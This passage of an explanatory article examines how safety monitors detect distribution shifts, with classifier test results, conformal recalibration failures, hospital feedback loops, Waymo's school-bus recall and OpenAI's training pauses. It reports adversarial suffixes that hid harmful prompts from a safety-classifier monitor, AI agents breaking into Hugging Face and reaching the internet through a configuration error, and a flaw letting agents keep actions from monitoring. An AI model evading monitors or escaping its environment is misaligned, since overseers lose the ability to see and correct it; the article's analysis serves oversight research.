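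Harmless variety in ordinary use causes the same reaction. Leong assembled 3,768 prompts from five sources, including coding questions, creative writing and long conversations, all of which DeBERTa rated as safe. On this mixed traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, a 5.4-fold increase. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. Without that reset, a system that became more cautious after each alarm would often have tightened for no reason, and its operators might have learned to ignore it.

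The opposite failure, missing real violations, is more dangerous. Leong streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa past the monitor. DeBERTa scored the intact ones at about 0.01, the same as harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, even though every prompt was a violation. The set is small, and the software cut off the suffix in four of the 22 prompts, so these results don't give a general miss rate. Whatever the rate, an attack that successfully manipulates the score is also hidden from anyone who watches only the score.

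Leong recommends a rolling reference for services whose harmless traffic changes gradually. It replaces old reference scores with newer ones, which should reduce false alarms. But if harmful prompts increase slowly enough, they enter the reference too, and the monitor then treats them as normal.

### Recalibration that does nothing

After an alarm, the system has to decide what to do without new labels. Leong used weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to old errors on prompts that resemble the new traffic. For each prompt, the prediction set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the system abstains unless it contains exactly one. The target coverage was 90%. For reworded harmful prompts, the results were:

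| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, without weighting | After, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

For three of the four classifiers, the recalibration ran without an error message but changed almost nothing. To find the weights, the software trains a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. These representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the simple model could separate old from new perfectly. The software therefore treated every old prompt as unlike the new traffic and gave all 300 the minimum weight of 0.1, which had no effect because the weights were all equal.

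The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, didn't reveal the problem. It measures how many old examples contribute to the result, and a high value is normally good. Here it was 300 out of 300, the maximum, because all the weights were equal.

The equal weights raised the cut-off slightly, for a reason unrelated to the new traffic. The formula gives each of the 300 old errors a weight of 0.1 and the new prompt a weight of 1, so the total is 300 × 0.1 + 1 = 31. Ninety percent of that total is 27.9, the weight of 279 old errors, so the cut-off moves to the 93rd percentile of the old errors, compared with about the 90th without weighting. Leong attributes at least part of the small improvements to this artefact.

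Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed the weighting for public jailbreak prompts, the only kind of shift on which Leong tested the compression. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weighting failed again for both models.

The test was hard for every method because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted examples were labelled harmful. Errors on the calibration prompts therefore gave no information about how the classifier treats harmful ones. The model that reworded the prompts also sometimes produced a refusal instead, and these refusals kept the label "harmful". For both reasons, the coverage figures are a poor guide to what a real service would lose. The collapse of the weights is more likely to occur in a real service, since it happened with all three kinds of shift that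 Leong tested for recalibration.

### Tracking the error rate when labels arrive

If some labels arrive, the monitor can test whether the model's performance has worsened. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that a warning system should ignore changes that leave performance intact. Their method tracks the model's risk, meaning its average loss, with an anytime-valid range of plausible values. An operator can wait to call in an expert or retrain the model until the evidence shows a significant rise in risk. A new mix of harmless prompts would not set off the alarm if the classifier handled them as well as before.

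*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) frames the task in a similar way. The paper takes the expected loss under normal conditions, R₀, as a benchmark. It then tests whether the average risk since monitoring began,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

has risen too far above R₀. The aim is to limit the chance of a false alarm while detecting harmful shifts as soon as possible.

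An error rate averaged over all cases since the start rises slowly after a long good record, just as the heating controller reacted slowly after a warm summer. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of its first 10,000 cases and in 20% after that, and the operator will tolerate an average of up to 7%. The average passes 7% only after about 1,540 cases at the higher error rate, even without an allowance for statistical uncertainty. An average over the last 1,000 cases would pass 7% after about 133, but chance alone typically moves that average by 0.7 percentage points. If each label takes a month to arrive, the operator detects the change a month later with either average.

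*WATCH* (2025) uses betting to separate expected changes from unexpected ones. An ordinary conformal test ranks each new score among the old ones. If the new score is higher than 97 of 99 old scores, its p-value is 3/100, since three of the 100 scores, including the new one, are at least that high. Small p-values are rare under exchangeability, so someone who bets on them is unlikely to win much unless the data have changed.

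The paper's weighted version allows for a change the operator already knows about. Suppose 10 of the 99 old images were taken at night and 89 during the day, and night images now make up just over half of the traffic. Each night image then counts ten times as much as a day image. If the new image and the two with higher scores are all night images, the weighting raises the p-value from 0.03 to 30/199, or about 0.15, so the new image's high score is less surprising.

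The size of the bet determines how much this matters. One common bet, which Leong also used, multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by 3.5, while a p-value of 0.15 multiplies it by only 1.1 and one of 0.5 roughly halves it. The unweighted test would soon raise an alarm about night images, while the weighted test would raise one only after evidence that the model is doing worse than the new mix explains. However, the weighted test needs correct weights, and the weights can collapse, as they did in Leong's recalibration.

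Leong tested a simpler, unweighted betting monitor on the safety classifiers. With the same settings for every classifier, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams, while the KS monitor's rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%. The trade-off was missed shifts on the two large classifiers, where it detected only 57% to 77% of them. It detected every shift on the two small ones.

### When treatment removes the evidence

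In hospitals, a label can be misleading even when it arrives on time, because staff act on the prediction before the outcome occurs. Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of a dangerous infection. It flags 1,000 patients whose risk would be 30% without treatment, and does not flag 9,000 patients whose risk is 2%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, which prevents two-thirds of their infections.

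| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infections among flagged patients | 300 | 100 |
| Infections among the others | 180 | 180 |
| Share of alerts followed by an infection | 30% | 10% |
| Share of infections that the model flagged | 62.5% | 35.7% |

The model's predictions are identical in both columns. Its record looks much worse in the second because the alerts led to treatment that prevented infections. With a perfect treatment, no alert would be followed by an infection.

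Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Unless the new model accounts for the treatment, it will estimate a 10% risk for patients with these symptoms. If the hospital treats only patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, it will stop treating this group, and infections in the group will rise from 100 to 300. A model retrained on the new records will then estimate a 30% risk and restore the alerts, so the hospital could alternate between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

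Adjusting the threshold by feedback fails in a similar way. Suppose the hospital wants at least 20% of its alerts to precede an infection. Because treatment prevents two-thirds of infections, the hospital would meet that target only if the flagged patients' average risk without treatment were at least 60%. The rule would therefore keep raising the threshold, and many patients who need treatment would lose it.

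The hospital needs to know what would have happened without treatment. The corrections for missing feedback can estimate this only if some flagged patients go untreated for reasons in the records, and deliberately withholding treatment is hard to justify once doctors know it works. Records from before the model was introduced avoid the problem but become outdated. The size of the distortion in a real hospital depends on how often staff act on the alerts and how well the treatment works, so an evaluation has to record both.

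A safety margin also prevents the violations that would show why it is needed. In a hospital, relaxing the margin until violations return would mean withholding treatment until more patients fell ill.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

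Waymo told the regulator that it had finished correcting the software in all affected cars on 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The defect could make a car pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. Waymo reported no collisions in the filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

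The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. Opening the query does not establish that the correction failed.

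The timing of the incidents shows that the correction did not end the violations, but not that they became more frequent. NHTSA's earlier investigation ran for about a month before the correction was complete and nearly a year afterwards, so more incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped. To compare the rates, the agency would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, and whether schools and police were watching equally closely in both.

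Waymo says in its defence that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, but the same difficulty applies to this count. A citation requires someone to record the violation and an authority to act on it, so the count can miss incidents that NHTSA's includes. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are running. The absence of citations may still reflect a real improvement, since eight months includes many school days, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often Waymo's vehicles encountered school buses.

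People made all these adjustments. Schools and members of the public reported violations, engineers changed the software, and a regulator is deciding whether the change was enough. The case is evidence about how hard it is to confirm a correction from reported violations, but not about rules that adjust a car's caution automatically.

### How AI developers pause and resume

Companies that train the most capable AI models have recently tightened their own limits after incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some advanced training.

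Under OpenAI's new procedures, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. Unlike the basic update rule, this procedure treats an unresolved alert as a reason for caution.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, which its environment was supposed to block. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a statement the company made during the pause, in which it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The company also said it expected to have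 to pause again.

OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Before restarting training, it finished its investigation and strengthened its defences, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication. Its frontier models now train without a live internet connection. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

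These conditions require evidence gathered for the purpose, which is a better basis for relaxing caution than a few days without incident. But OpenAI's public promise set no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of break-out attempts that had to fail. The company itself judged whether it was confident enough to resume, and it had a strong interest in resuming. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it was still working towards.

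Software does part of the tightening by pausing the related jobs when monitors detect that a model has reached the real internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system fails.

A fast stop helps only if someone or something detects the problem. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. After the July break-in, OpenAI began a review that led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it was still finding violations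 well after they happened.

### Automatic rules in the field

The systems differ in how much of the adjustment they leave to people:

| System | Reason for more caution | Who tightens | Who relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone link | A failed packet | Software | Software |
| Bank capital | Many exceptions in 250 days | A formula, unless supervisors intervene | The same formula |
| Waymo cars near school buses | Reported violations | Engineers | – |
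| OpenAI's frontier training | An escape or an unresolved alert | Software and staff | Staff |

Mobile networks provide by far the most experience with a fully automatic loop, but their violations are frequent, harmless and visible almost immediately. There is very little comparable field evidence for machine-learning systems whose errors are rare, harmful or hard to see. Researchers have tested adaptive conformal inference and related rules mainly in simulations, on recorded data and in short trials with real robots. Even the preregistered test on the Texas electricity grid only scored forecasts, without controlling anything. Leong evaluated the alarm and the recalibration only separately.

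The incidents at Waymo and OpenAI can't fill this gap, because people chose the response each time and no comparison group kept its old level of caution. A useful field trial would compare an automatic rule with a well-chosen fixed margin under the same conditions. Its operators would record every change to the margin and use an independent check, such as human review of a random sample of cases, to estimate how many violations were missing from the log.
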